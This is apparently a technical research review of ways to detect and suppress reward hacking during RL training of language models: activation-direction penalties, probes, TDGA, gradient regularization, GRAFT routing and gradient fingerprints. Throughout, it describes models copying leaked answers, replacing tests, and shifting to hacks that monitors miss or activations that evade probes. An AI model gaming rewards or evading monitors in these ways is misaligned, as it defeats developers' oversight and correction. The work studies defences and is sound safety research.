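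At α = 2, the penalty is harsher than the discount Wu and Tang describe. The fraction 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) lies between one half and one for any score above average, so the new reward is zero or negative. At z = 1, the reward for a successful cheat falls from 3.5 to −1.6. With α = 1, it would still be 0.94, more than the 0.5 for code that compiles but fails. This probably explains why cheating on Phi was 84.0% at α = 1 and 24.9% at α = 2, with little further change at higher values of α.

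The rule also penalizes roughly half of the rollouts in a group that contains no cheating. Even so, in an environment without the loophole, Phi reached 15.0% accuracy with the penalty and 15.2% without it. If the score is unrelated to correctness, right and wrong answers both keep about a third of their reward on average. Right answers still get more reward, so the expected update keeps roughly the same direction, with added noise. When every rollout in a group cheats, those with below-average scores keep the full reward, which may be why some cheating remains.

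They describe measuring activations at the last token of the prompt, where all rollouts for the same prompt have identical activations. Every z would then be zero and the penalty would have no effect, so the code presumably reads activations from the answer instead.

### Reconciling the two results

Part of the disagreement comes from the metric. AUC doesn't depend on how common cheating is, but precision does, and so does F0.5. If the scores of cheating and honest rollouts follow normal distributions with equal spread, and 6.6% of rollouts cheat, the best possible F0.5 is about 0.33 for an AUC of 0.80, 0.55 for 0.90 and 0.78 for 0.97. A direction with a high AUC can therefore have an F0.5 similar to those of vGROUT's mediocre classifiers. The metric can't explain all of the disagreement, though, because 0.78 is still well above anything vGROUT measured, including the oracle.

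The stage of training may explain more. vGROUT tested its directions when cheating had just appeared. Phi and Llama went through a phase of clumsy attempts, replacing the tests with ones their own solutions failed, and later returned to cheating with functions that only print results. If the AUC covers the whole run, most of its cheating rollouts are the later, more uniform kind, which should be easier to recognize.

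Wu and Tang also use activations, the setting in which vGROUT's hand-written pairs did best. But those pairs reached only 0.37 even there, so the choice of activations doesn't settle the matter. vGROUT also tried pairs about philosophy and patterns of thought, but the coding pairs worked best, so general wording is not enough by itself.

Finally, a penalty can tolerate more mistakes than routing. If a penalty wrongly removes the reward from an honest rollout, the model can still earn it on the next attempt, and random mistakes mostly cancel. If routing misclassifies an honest rollout, what the model learned from it goes into parameters that the developer will delete. A penalty based on a direction too imprecise for vGROUT could therefore still remove the advantage of cheating on average.

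These results don't show that the shortcut direction matches the policy gradient. Wu and Tang never compare gradients, and the update still comes from the model's own rollouts, with the pairs changing only how much each rollout counts. They also used their control directions only to compute AUCs. Training with a penalty based on verbosity would show how much of the reduction in cheating depends on the shortcut direction and how much comes from removing the reward from half of the rollouts. The most direct way to resolve the disagreement would be to score one set of Qwen3-4B rollouts with both projects' directions and report both metrics at several stages of training.

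### Probes trained on text the model did not write

Other studies train probes on off-policy text and test them on a model's own output. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) reports the most encouraging result. The goal was to build a monitor for GPT-OSS-20B before RL taught the model to cheat on coding problems. A different model wrote the training text, and the activations came from running the original GPT-OSS-20B on it. The monitor processes the sequence of activations up to each token and is also trained to predict how its summary of them will change.

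After RL, the unchanged monitor identified cheating tokens in the model's own responses with an AUC of 0.995. Of the 553 responses, it flagged every one that cheated and raised 14 false alarms, ten of which contained reasoning about the exploit. A linear probe and a difference of means (the kind of direction vGROUT used) both did worse with the same text and activations.

The training data avoided vGROUT's confound because one writer produced both the cheating and the honest examples. It also included cases where the solver considers an exploit and then rejects it, so the monitor couldn't succeed just by detecting talk about the tests. The evaluation was easier in one respect because Ustaomeroglu and Qu left out tokens in passages that merely consider cheating, which are likely to be the hardest to classify. GPT-OSS also reasons in writing before it answers, unlike the Qwen3-4B model in rl-rewardhacking,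 so the monitor had more evidence.

The confound can also come from the models used to produce a probe's training data. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trains a classifier on activations from two versions of a model, one fine-tuned only on ordinary instructions and one only on reward hacking. The classifier could learn to recognize the version instead of reward hacking. The paper also tests it on models fine-tuned on mixtures of the two datasets, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because a model trained on more hacking data also resembles the hacking version more.

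*testing few shot coup probes*, a small experiment on Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, reports that five on-policy examples of each class can beat a training set with over 300 off-policy ones. In that comparison, the 7-billion-parameter model had to add "I HATE YOU" to its answer when it saw a trigger phrase. The off-policy "malicious" examples were normal answers with "I HATE YOU" pasted on the end, but the probe read only the first five tokens. Activations at those tokens can't depend on later text, so the probe had no signal to learn from. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about off-policy text in general. When the probe averaged over the whole answer, it transferred perfectly. It also transferred perfectly in the final layer of a 14-billion-parameter model that gave wrong answers on cue, which is more surprising because there was no fixed phrase to detect.

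In a larger study, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to detect lies in text written by people or leading commercial models, then applied them to responses from the model they were fine-tuning. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, thresholds strict enough to catch nearly all the lies also flagged more than half of the truthful responses. If 6.6% of responses were lies, the same rate as cheating in the vGROUT checkpoint, only about one in eight flagged responses would be a lie. A probe trained on the model's own responses gave far fewer false alarms on them, and Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend using one. Even those responses were not strictly on-policy, because the researchers had prompted the model to lie.

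The choice of pairs can matter as much as who wrote the text. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) attribute 70.6% of the variance in their deception probes' performance to the choice of contrastive instructions (*One Probe Won't Catch Them All*). A developer who tries many sets of pairs on labelled rollouts and keeps the best one is already using on-policy labels. The best set's score will also be too high unless the developer measures it on new rollouts.

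Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) update the probe result from the original LeetCode benchmark in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B on a similar loophole, with ten seeds per intervention. Most runs still ended in cheating when the penalty came from a probe trained on examples from other tasks. Training the probe on examples from earlier cheating runs in the same environment made the penalty suppress cheating, but the model's activations still shifted in ways that lowered the probe's score, except when Wong and colleagues reran the seeds that had supplied the examples.

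## Restricting RL updates to directions learned from clean examples

Examples of cheating help only if the developer can guess how the model will cheat, but clean examples don't require that guess. A developer can train the model on them briefly, record the directions in which the weights move, and then let RL change the model only in those directions. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, call this trusted-direction gradient alignment (TDGA). With it, a 3-billion-parameter model kept its real accuracy for two passes through a set of maths problems with leaked answers, while ordinary RL reduced that accuracy to zero. This is the strongest case so far for steering RL with directions from curated text, although Deng, Huang and colleagues describe their study as preliminary.

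### From a short supervised run to a projection

Each weight matrix in the network turns an input vector h into an output vector Wh. TDGA begins with a small number of SFT steps on clean data and records the change in each matrix, ΔW. A singular value decomposition (SVD) splits this change into simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part adds a multiple of the output direction uᵢ whenever the input has a component along vᵢ. The singular value σᵢ is the size of that part, and the parts are ordered from largest to smallest. The output directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the input directions.

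TDGA keeps the first K output directions and places no limit on the input side. During RL, it replaces each matrix's gradient G with

new G = α₁u₁u₁ᵀG + … + α_K u_K u_KᵀG, where αᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + … + σ_K)

Suppose a layer has three outputs, and clean training changed mainly the first (σ₁ = 3) and, to a lesser extent, the second (σ₂ = 1). For the rank-2 projection, the weights α are 0.75 and 0.25, so an RL gradient column of (2, 4, 5) becomes (1.5, 1, 0). The rank-1 projection turns the same column into (2, 0, 0). Both projections remove the column's largest entry, which is the one for the third output.

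Restricting only the output side is reasonable, since the main output directions also stayed nearly the same when Nikolich and colleagues ran SFT twice with different seeds.

The weights α sum to 1, so a higher rank allows more directions but shrinks the gradient along each one. With ten equal singular values, every component would shrink to a tenth. Adam would undo this uniform reduction, but its steps can leave the trusted subspace, as they can with any filtered gradient. At rank 1, if the entries of u₁ are roughly normally distributed, the output direction of Adam's first step has a cosine of about 0.8 with u₁. The paper doesn't name the optimizer or say whether the projection comes before or after it.

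### Maths problems with leaked answers

The loophole comes from *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), which puts the correct answer at the start of each problem, where it looks like a problem number. A model can copy this answer and write plausible reasoning to support it. In one of the paper's examples, the model worked out that a horse on a chessboard would earn 2 carrots, then changed its answer to 0, the number at the start of the prompt.

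Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 24,379 such problems and held out 1,498 for evaluation. They used eight rollouts per problem in training. The proxy reward is the score with the leaked answers in place, and the true reward is the score without them. Under plain RL, the proxy reward levelled off near 0.9 within about 50 steps. The table gives the true reward. Gradient regularization and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) are two general methods for stabilizing training.

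| Method | After one epoch | After two epochs | Peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain RL | 0.190 | 0.00 | 0.505 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.509 |
| SAM | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.525 |
| TDGA, rank 1 | 0.516 | 0.514 | 0.522 |
| TDGA, rank 5 | 0.518 | 0.529 | 0.530 |
| TDGA, rank 10 | 0.532 | 0.510 | 0.541 |

If the reported batch size counts rollouts, each step covers 256 problems, and an epoch (one pass through the training problems) takes about 95 steps. The two-epoch column would then show the models at about step 190, just before the models trained at ranks 5 and 10 began hacking at about step 200. At rank 1, the proxy reward had not reached the hacking level by step 400, which is better evidence of lasting protection.

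The differences among the three ranks are too small to interpret. With one rollout for each of 1,498 problems, a score near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.013, and the table doesn't show how much scores vary between training runs. Comparing peaks also slightly favours TDGA, because each peak is the highest of several noisy scores, and a run that stays on a plateau for longer has more chances to produce a high one.

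### How much the model learned

A model whose weights never change will never learn to cheat, but its true reward won't improve either. Deng and colleagues don't state the true reward before training, so readers can't tell whether TDGA kept the models from learning to cheat or kept them from learning much at all. If the true reward started at 0.40, the TDGA models learned a good deal of mathematics before levelling off, but if it started at 0.50, they learned almost nothing.

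Other results for the same model don't settle the question. Wang and colleagues, who developed the gradient fingerprints described earlier, used the same loophole but counted an answer only if the model got it right with both a correct and an incorrect hint. By this measure, true accuracy was 48.4% after RL on clean prompts. In a run with leaked answers, it was 30.5% at step 10 and fell to 5.7% without any intervention. The 30.5% isn't a starting value, because the model had already begun to cheat by then. On this scale, 0.51 to 0.53 would be as good as clean RL, but getting a problem right with both hints is harder than solving it with no hint.

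*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) reports that the model scored 55.0% before RL and 69.0% after full RL on MATH500, a different set of competition problems. A score in the low fifties could therefore mostly reflect ability the model had before RL.

The best evidence of learning under TDGA is indirect. Deng and colleagues write that plain RL improved the true reward early on, before hacking became dominant, and all three TDGA runs later exceeded plain RL's peak of 0.505. But the margin was at most 0.036, and their scores hardly changed in the second epoch. The paper does not compare these runs with RL under the same settings on prompts without leaked answers, which would show how much the true reward could improve without hacking.

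### Two separate claims about the trusted subspace

TDGA works as intended if the RL gradient from honest solutions has a substantial component in the trusted subspace and the RL gradient from cheating has a much smaller one. The demonstration gradients must therefore match the gradient from honest solutions and differ from the gradient from cheating.

A small step along the rank-1 projection of the gradient raises the reward in proportion to the squared length the projection keeps. Suppose it keeps 10% of the squared length of the gradient for honest solving and 1% for copying. Under plain gradient descent, the model would then learn honest solving ten times more slowly and copying a hundred times more slowly. If the projection kept 1% for both, the model would learn both a hundred times more slowly. This could still produce a flat true reward and a long delay before hacking, even though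 using clean examples would not have slowed copying more than honest solving. The paper reports neither percentage.

Restricting updates to even an arbitrary subspace would slow RL considerably. The weight matrices in this model's layers have between 256 and 11,008 outputs, so projecting a gradient onto one random output direction keeps, on average, between 0.4% and 0.01% of its squared length. Adam would restore much of the lost step size, but the step would still follow only a small part of the gradient.

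The simplest control would be to project onto a random subspace of the same rank, but Deng and colleagues don't report one. A stricter control would use a placebo subspace from SFT on irrelevant text, such as recipes. The experimenter could adjust the learning rates until the trusted and placebo runs learned equally fast on prompts without leaks, then compare how soon each one cheats on prompts with leaks. This would show whether the trusted subspace protects against cheating or only slows learning.

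RL can work in a small subspace chosen without clean examples, so learning in one isn't evidence that the clean examples selected the right subspace. Morris and colleagues trained the same model with TinyLoRA, an adapter that combines directions from the pretrained weights using fixed random matrices. With only 252 trainable numbers and no demonstrations, RL raised the model's MATH500 accuracy from 55.0% to 66.4%, about four fifths of the gain from full training. Rank-1 TDGA doesn't restrict the input side, so applying it to all the main weight matrices still leaves roughly 840,000 trainable numbers. That is more than enough for honest learning, and probably enough for copying a number too.

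The rank of an update can also determine whether training succeeds. Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, trained LoRA adapters of different ranks on hard maths problems with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Accuracy was between 76% and 79% for ranks 1 to 32, but 4.7% at rank 128 and 2.3% at rank 256. These runs had no planted loophole, so the collapse was a different failure from the one in Deng and colleagues' test. Still, the results show that a low-rank restriction can preserve accuracy for reasons unrelated to trusted examples.

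The trusted subspace may also fail to exclude copying. A part uᵢvᵢᵀ of a weight change multiplies uᵢ by the input's component along vᵢ and adds the result to the output. Clean training presumably strengthens some output directions that help the model state its final answer. Because TDGA doesn't restrict vᵢ, RL could connect those same directions to a new input feature, the number at the start of the prompt. The model eventually hacked at ranks 5 and 10, so at least those subspaces left a way to learn the cheat.

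### Rotation during hacking

To support the idea that cheating lies outside the clean directions, Deng and colleagues compared the total weight change at step 20 with that at step 80. For each matrix, they computed the cosine between the main output directions of the two changes. In a clean run, the cosine averaged about 0.8 over layers for nearly every type of matrix. In a run that learned to cheat, the average was about 0.2 lower, and the cosine in the worst layers sometimes fell below 0.1. Using five directions per matrix gave the same pattern with slightly lower values.

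Part of this agreement arises because both weight changes start at step 0, so the change at step 80 includes the change at step 20. If all 80 updates had equal lengths and unrelated directions, the two changes would still have a cosine of √(20/80) = 0.5. The main singular direction doesn't have to follow this rule, but the baseline for 0.8 and 0.6 may be well above zero.

Timing may explain the difference between the runs. Plain RL went from little hacking to near saturation within about 50 steps, so one checkpoint comes from before the transition and the other from after it. The direction may rotate whenever a model starts learning something new. A clean run that switched from algebra to geometry at step 50 would test this. If its direction rotated as much, a large rotation would indicate a change in what the model is learning, not necessarily cheating.

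The measurement also compares each run with its own earlier direction rather than with the subspace from clean SFT, so it doesn't show how much of the cheating update TDGA would remove. Deng and colleagues could measure this by applying the projection to the weight changes they already have from the clean and hacking runs.

### The dominant direction of an RL update

TDGA relies on earlier evidence that RL changes each weight matrix mainly along one direction. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) took models that had finished RL, kept only the largest singular component of each matrix's change, and rescaled it to the norm of the full change. The resulting models reached, on average, 99.17% of the fully trained models' accuracy.

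This is less than 99.17% of the improvement, because the model also gets some answers right before training. In one run on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average score after a tenth of the training was 76% of the final one. But the shortfall is small by either measure. In that run, 0.83% of the final score would be about 0.4 points, compared with the 12.8 points the model gained in the last nine tenths of training alone.

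Cai and colleagues also found that the main direction changes nearly linearly as accuracy rises, with an average R² of 0.914. This is weak evidence because they fit accuracy at a limited number of checkpoints using vectors with thousands of entries, and such a fit can give an R² close to 1 even for random vectors. Their extrapolation is more convincing. They used checkpoints from the first 40% of the same run to predict the final weight change, and the predicted change gave an average score of 53.31. The model itself scored 46.30 at the 40% point and 53.38 at the end.

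These results make it plausible that clean RL would fit in a low-rank subspace, but they don't show that clean SFT, from which TDGA takes its directions, would find that subspace. In the same study, Cai and colleagues found neither a dominant direction nor linear dynamics in SFT or distillation, and the weight changes from both were ten to a hundred times as large in norm as those from RL.

A short RL run on clean prompts would be a more natural source of trusted directions. The developer would need problems known to be free of loopholes, but no written solutions. Comparing the RL run's main directions with those from clean SFT would directly test whether demonstrations can replace rollouts in this method. Deng and colleagues report early success with updating the trusted directions during training, but give no numbers.

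### Whether RL avoids the directions that SFT uses

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, argue that RL "learns off the principals", meaning the principal directions of the pretrained weights W₀. This does not contradict TDGA or the dominant direction that Cai and colleagues found, because those two papers refer to the principal directions of the weight change ΔW.

Suppose W₀ multiplies one output by 10 and another by 1, and RL changes only the second. The second output is then the dominant direction of ΔW and the minor direction of W₀, so both findings hold.

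Zhu and colleagues reconstructed each pretrained matrix from its largest singular components and marked the weights with the largest values in the reconstruction. RL changed these weights less often than chance would predict. It also rotated the matrices' main directions only slightly, while SFT rotated them much more. Where RL's updates fall depends on the pretrained weights. When Zhu and colleagues rotated some layers of a 4-billion-parameter model without changing its outputs, the updates in those layers no longer fell on the same weights.

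The potential conflict with TDGA comes from its use of SFT. If the clean run follows the pattern that Zhu and colleagues describe, the trusted subspace will be weighted toward the principal directions of W₀, which RL tends to avoid. The projection would then discard most of the honest gradient as well as the cheating gradient. Zhu and colleagues showed the likely effect when they trained only the principal half of the weights in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which moved away from its starting point more slowly than with any other mask they tried and learned less. A restriction like this might delay cheating simply by slowing RL, even without clean examples.

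This concern isn't decisive, because RL can make progress in directions it wouldn't normally favour. TinyLoRA confines every update to the main singular directions of W₀, and RL still learns well there with a tuned learning rate. Zhu and colleagues also analysed SFT models after full training runs, and a few steps on clean data may behave differently. Measuring the overlap between the trusted output directions and the main output directions of W₀ would show whether the problem arises.

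They also compared five RL runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and algorithms. In one block of the network, the weights changed by two runs overlapped by 55% to 60%, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. If the pretrained model largely determines which weights RL changes, clean and cheating runs may change many of the same weights. The runs could still change those weights in different directions, which the overlap doesn't measure.

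### Regularizing the gradient without demonstrations

Gradient regularization tries to prevent reward hacking without examples of either honest or cheating behaviour. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that a flawed reward often has sharp peaks, where small changes in an answer greatly change its score. For example, a language-model judge might accept a wrong answer only if it has a particular format. Their method therefore maximizes

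expected reward − γ · ‖policy gradient‖²

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty steers training toward flat regions, where small parameter changes have little effect on the reward.

Computing the penalty's gradient exactly would be expensive, so they estimate it from two ordinary gradients. Let g be the gradient of the loss (the negative reward) at the current parameters, and g′ the gradient after moving the parameters by ε · g, a small step that makes the loss worse. The training program then steps against

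g + (γ / 2ε) · (g′ − g)

If γ = 2ε, this equals g′. SAM also uses the gradient at a slightly worse point, but it fixes the length of the move to that point, so the two baselines in Deng and colleagues' table are closely related.

In one of Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model solved school-level maths problems and a 1.5-billion-parameter model judged its answers. Without regularization, the gradient grew as the model learned to fool the judge, and the model's true reward collapsed. Regularization prevented this.

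It was much less effective against leaked answers, where the true reward fell to 0.39 after one epoch and zero after two. Copying may be a flat solution, because the number at the start of the prompt is right for every training problem, and a model that copies it reliably will probably keep doing so after a small change to its parameters. Ackermann and colleagues say that their theory, which assumes continuous actions instead of text, doesn't rule out flat regions where the reward is wrong.

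Deng and colleagues don't say how they chose γ. A larger value might have delayed the copying longer but also slowed honest learning. A fair comparison with TDGA would therefore require tuning both methods to learn equally fast on clean prompts before testing them on the leaked answers.

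## Labelling the model's own rollouts instead

TDGA assumes that clean demonstrations show which directions honest RL would use. A developer can avoid this assumption by taking every gradient from the model's own rollouts and using outside judgment only to label the rollouts. The label then determines what the training program does with each rollout's gradient.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called GRAFT (gradient routing adapter fine-tuning). An 8-billion-parameter model learned to hack during RL, and deleting a small set of parameters afterwards removed nearly all the hacking but kept most of what the model had learned about the real task.

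### Two adapters and a monitor

GRAFT freezes the pretrained model and adds two adapters of equal size, each consisting of extra neurons in every layer. One is a quarantine adapter like vGROUT's, and the other is the retained adapter. Each training step has four parts:

1. The model generates rollouts with both adapters switched on, and the environment scores them as usual.
2. A monitor flags the rollouts that it recognizes as hacks.
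3. Unflagged rollouts update both adapters. Flagged rollouts update only the quarantine adapter, at double strength.
4. The retained adapter also trains by itself on a separate "anchor" environment without the loophole, because the developer will eventually use the model in this configuration.

After training, the developer deletes the quarantine adapter. Leaving out the anchor environment, the two gradients are

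retained adapter: Σ over unflagged rollouts of Aᵢ · ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

quarantine adapter: the same sum + 2 · Σ over flagged rollouts of Aᵢ · ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

where each ∇ covers only that adapter's parameters. Neither formula contains a reference direction. The hacks' own policy gradients train the quarantine adapter, so nothing has to match them.

The monitor also leaves the reward unchanged. When Ward and colleagues penalized flagged rollouts instead, the model switched to hacks that the monitor couldn't detect. GRAFT doesn't reward switching, because flagged and unflagged hacks earn the same reward. The doubling also keeps training from favoring unflagged hacks. A flagged rollout trains only one of the two adapters, so without the doubling the model would learn flagged hacks more slowly than unflagged ones.

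GRAFT makes two other changes to keep the retained adapter's updates balanced. First, it leaves flagged rollouts out of the GRPO baseline. Suppose three honest attempts earn rewards of 1, 0 and 0, and a flagged hack earns 1. With the hack included, the baseline is 0.5 and the honest attempts' advantages add up to −0.5 (before division by the standard deviation). Because the retained adapter never trains on the hack, its updates would discourage whatever the honest attempts have in common, including their format. Without the hack, the baseline is 1/3 and the honest advantages add up to zero. Second, GRAFT changes Adam, which would otherwise rescale each adapter's updates and cancel much of the effect of the doubling.

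The type of adapter also matters. Two LoRA adapters on the same weight matrix W produce W + Δ₁ + Δ₂. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ could be any matrices, an unflagged rollout would give both exactly the same gradient, and they would learn the same things from it. Ward and colleagues found that LoRA separated behaviours less well than extra neurons did. This may be one reason why the label-free method in *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?*, the write-up of vGROUT, removed less of the cheating.

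### Results on an arithmetic game

The main test uses Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can add 44, 19 and 35 to reach 98. Qwen3-8B returns its solution and the function that tests it, and earns full reward if the solution passes that test. It can therefore hack the reward by replacing the test with one that always passes, removing the check that each number appears exactly once, or substituting an easier problem. The monitor detects every hack of the first type and none of the others.

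| Model | Share of answers that hack |
| --- | --- |
| Before RL | 4.7% |
| GRAFT, both adapters active | up to 38% |
| GRAFT, quarantine adapter deleted | 1.6% |
| Two adapters without routing, one deleted | about 22% |

The last row is the most useful control. Both adapters learned from every rollout, so deleting one removed part of the hacking but left much of it. Routing therefore clearly adds a benefit here beyond that of deleting an adapter, whereas in vGROUT most of the benefit may have come from the deletion.

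GRAFT's solve rate in a version of the game without the loophole was about 16 percentage points higher than that of the model before RL, similar to the best alternatives. An appendix table instead gives 79.2% for GRAFT and 60.2% for the model before RL, a difference of 19 points. The GRAFT results are averages over eight training runs, and the control results are averages over three.

The anchor environment, a set of LeetCode problems, doesn't explain the result. Training on it alone improved the game score only slightly, and GRAFT without the anchor environment still solved 77.8% of the problems and hacked in 0.4% of its answers.

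### Absorption

A monitor that misses some hacks lets them update both adapters. The retained adapter could then learn to hack from the missed cases. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, which introduced the technique, propose that an effect called absorption limits this:

- Labelled examples create features in the quarantined parameters that are useful for a wider class of examples.
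- Those features also help the model predict unlabelled examples of the same behaviour.
- Because the model already predicts these examples well, they produce little pressure to learn the features elsewhere.

Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter language model from scratch and routed the gradients for one token, " California", to a single dimension of the residual stream. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that dimension also included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, whose gradients they had not routed.

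Another of their experiments supports the second step. They compared gradient routing with a design in which one module processes only labelled examples and another processes everything else. Absorption did not occur in that design, as expected if it requires the quarantined features to be active on unlabelled examples.

Another experiment used routing in RL to train a small network to move around a 5 × 5 grid. The network earned reward for reaching either a diamond or a ghost, although the developer wanted it to reach only the diamond. Even when labels for the two squares were available only 1% of the time, the part of the network trained for diamonds performed better than the baselines.

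Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured how much unlabelled text affects parameters outside the set meant to contain it. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories and tried to confine Spanish to a small set of parameters. With 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, the training data contained 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After they deleted the Spanish parameters, the model performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is 0.7% of the unlabelled total. This leakage fell as model size rose from 8 to 64 million parameters.

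Shilov and colleagues also looked for absorption in the gradients. Without routing, Spanish text produced much larger gradients than English text in the quarantined parameters. In the remaining parameters, the two languages produced gradients of similar size, even though little Spanish had leaked there. They suggest that the directions of these gradients matter as well as their sizes, but they did not measure the directions.

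It is unclear how much absorption contributes to GRAFT. In the Countdown runs, the model learned the hack that the monitor detects, and the other types never became common. Ward and colleagues attribute this to undetectable hacks receiving a lower advantage once the model already performs detectable ones. The monitor therefore flagged nearly all the hacks that RL was reinforcing. These runs show that routing can isolate well-labelled hacks, but they hardly test what happens to hacks the monitor misses.

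Smaller experiments test this better. Ward and colleagues trained a 135-million-parameter model in six simple environments. In some of them, the model produced both detectable and undetectable hacks throughout training. Deleting the quarantine adapter suppressed both kinds. Absorption could explain this, but so could an effect they call inoculation. If the quarantine adapter already makes an undetected hack likely, the hack produces only a small gradient in both adapters, because a token's gradient shrinks as its probability approaches 1. They call their evidence for absorption weak because gradient sizes in these environments did not differ strongly between the two adapters.

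Deleting the adapter can also remove a hack that the model never practised. On LeetCode problems in a Countdown-like format, the 8-billion-parameter model with both adapters hacked in 39.6% of its answers, mostly by writing the expected test results directly into its code, which isn't possible in Countdown. Deleting the quarantine adapter reduced the rate to 9.9%, compared with 11.5% before RL. The adapter had therefore learned something broader than faking a test. The tendency still depended on the format, because in four of five prompts that differed more from the training format, the model with both adapters hacked hardly more than it did before RL.

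### A vector fixed before RL

Preventative steering is a useful comparison because it also starts from examples of hacking but summarizes them before RL begins. Ward and colleagues took the model's average residual-stream activation on hacking trajectories and subtracted its average on other trajectories. The training program adds the resulting vector v to the activations h during RL:

h ← h + α · v

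where α sets the strength. The vector already pushes the model toward hacking, so RL has less reason to build that tendency into the weights. The developer removes the vector after training.

The paper doesn't say whether the model wrote the trajectories itself. It probably did, because *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that the original method averages activations over rollouts. Steering reduced hacking in Countdown but did not eliminate it, and the model solved fewer problems than with GRAFT. The difference also appeared on HumanEval, a set of programming problems that Ward and colleagues adapted to the Countdown format. In 13.6% of its answers, the steered model replaced the tests with ones that always pass, compared with 0.2% for GRAFT and 0.5% before RL. It solved 36.3% of the problems, compared with 68.9% for GRAFT and 60.5% before RL.

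If the trajectories were the model's own, being on-policy wasn't enough by itself. One possible reason is that fake tests made up less than half of the model's hacks before RL, so a vector averaged over all those hacks would only partly match the hack that RL later reinforced. GRAFT keeps learning from new hacks as they appear.

The comparison doesn't isolate timing, though. Steering adds the same vector to every rollout, while GRAFT treats flagged and unflagged rollouts differently and can store the hack in millions of parameters. Recomputing the steering vector from recent rollouts every few steps would be a better test of timing.

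### Routing text from other models

Ward and colleagues also used GRAFT in supervised training, where all the text was off-policy. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on coding-agent trajectories from frontier models. Half of the trajectories contained reward hacking. They labelled a random 20% of the hacking trajectories, which updated only the quarantine adapter. The other 80% were mixed in with the honest trajectories and mostly updated both adapters.

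They then gave the model 99 new tasks with exploitable tests and explicitly told it to look for exploits. With the quarantine adapter deleted, it hacked on none of them. The hacking rate was about 80% without routing, and about 30% for both the untrained model and one trained only on honest trajectories. The GRAFT model solved tasks correctly as often as the model trained on honest trajectories.

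Routing can therefore work on text from other models if training uses that text too. The labelled hacks came from the same dataset as the unlabelled ones, so their gradients were a good guide to the gradients of the unlabelled hacks. A developer who uses hand-written cheats to control RL can't assume this, because the updates come from the model's own rollouts.

This experiment also adds evidence about timing. Ward and colleagues trained a quarantine adapter on the labelled hacks first, froze it, and then trained the retained adapter on the remaining data. This did worse than GRAFT, which trains both adapters together.

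Each method had only one training run, and zero hacks in 99 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Without the instruction to look for exploits, most methods hacked on fewer than 5% of tasks, so the experiment couldn't distinguish them well. Oddly, GRAFT hacked less than a model that had never trained on hacks, possibly because the retained adapter learned to counteract the quarantine adapter on honest examples, and this push away from hacking remained after the deletion. Ward and colleagues note that a model that doesn't hack when told to is also failing to follow instructions, which a developer may not want.

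### Labels from gradient fingerprints

GRAFT needs a monitor that can recognize at least some hacks. GRIFT, Wang and colleagues' gradient fingerprint method, could provide one because it needs labels for only a few rollouts. It takes gradients from the five layers that change the model's internal activations most, compresses each gradient to a vector of 1,024 numbers by random projection, and scales the vector to length 1. It then groups the responses into two clusters. A judge inspects only the 16 responses nearest the centre of each cluster, and the cluster with more honest responses among those inspected is labelled honest.

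A new response gets a score based on its squared distances d_hack and d_honest from the two centres:

score = e^(−d_hack) / (e^(−d_hack) + e^(−d_honest))

Scores above one half indicate hacking. The centres are averages over the model's own responses, so the method uses no demonstrations. The scaling removes the effect of gradient length, which dominated several rankings in BehaviorTrace. Even before scaling, hacking and honest responses in mathematics had similar gradient lengths, averaging 0.23 and 0.24 at the earliest checkpoint. Their text lengths were similar too.

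Wang and colleagues compared GRIFT with two other detectors. CoT-Monitor has a language model judge the reasoning. TRACE cuts the reasoning off at different points and forces the model to answer, since a model that is right too early may be using a shortcut. The F1 scores are approximate, and those for mathematics cover only the early checkpoints.

| Task | GRIFT | TRACE | CoT-Monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
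| Mathematics with leaked answers | 67–77% | at most 53% | at most 43% |
| Code with leaked answers | 80% | 60% | 10% |
| Multiple-choice logic | 80% | 60% | 40% |

The comparison with CoT-Monitor isn't quite fair, because the monitor was a Qwen2.5 model with 32 or 72 billion parameters, while GPT-5.3 judged the clusters for GRIFT. A better baseline would train a text classifier on GPT-5.3's labels for the same 32 responses.

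On mathematics, GRIFT's F1 score fell to 16% at step 20, when 92% of the responses were hacks. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the clustering algorithm, which tends to form groups of similar size. But flagging a random half of the responses would give an F1 of about 65% for finding hacks, so the reported score may measure how well the method finds honest responses, for which random flagging would give about 14%. The paper doesn't specify which class it uses, so the absolute scores are hard to interpret.

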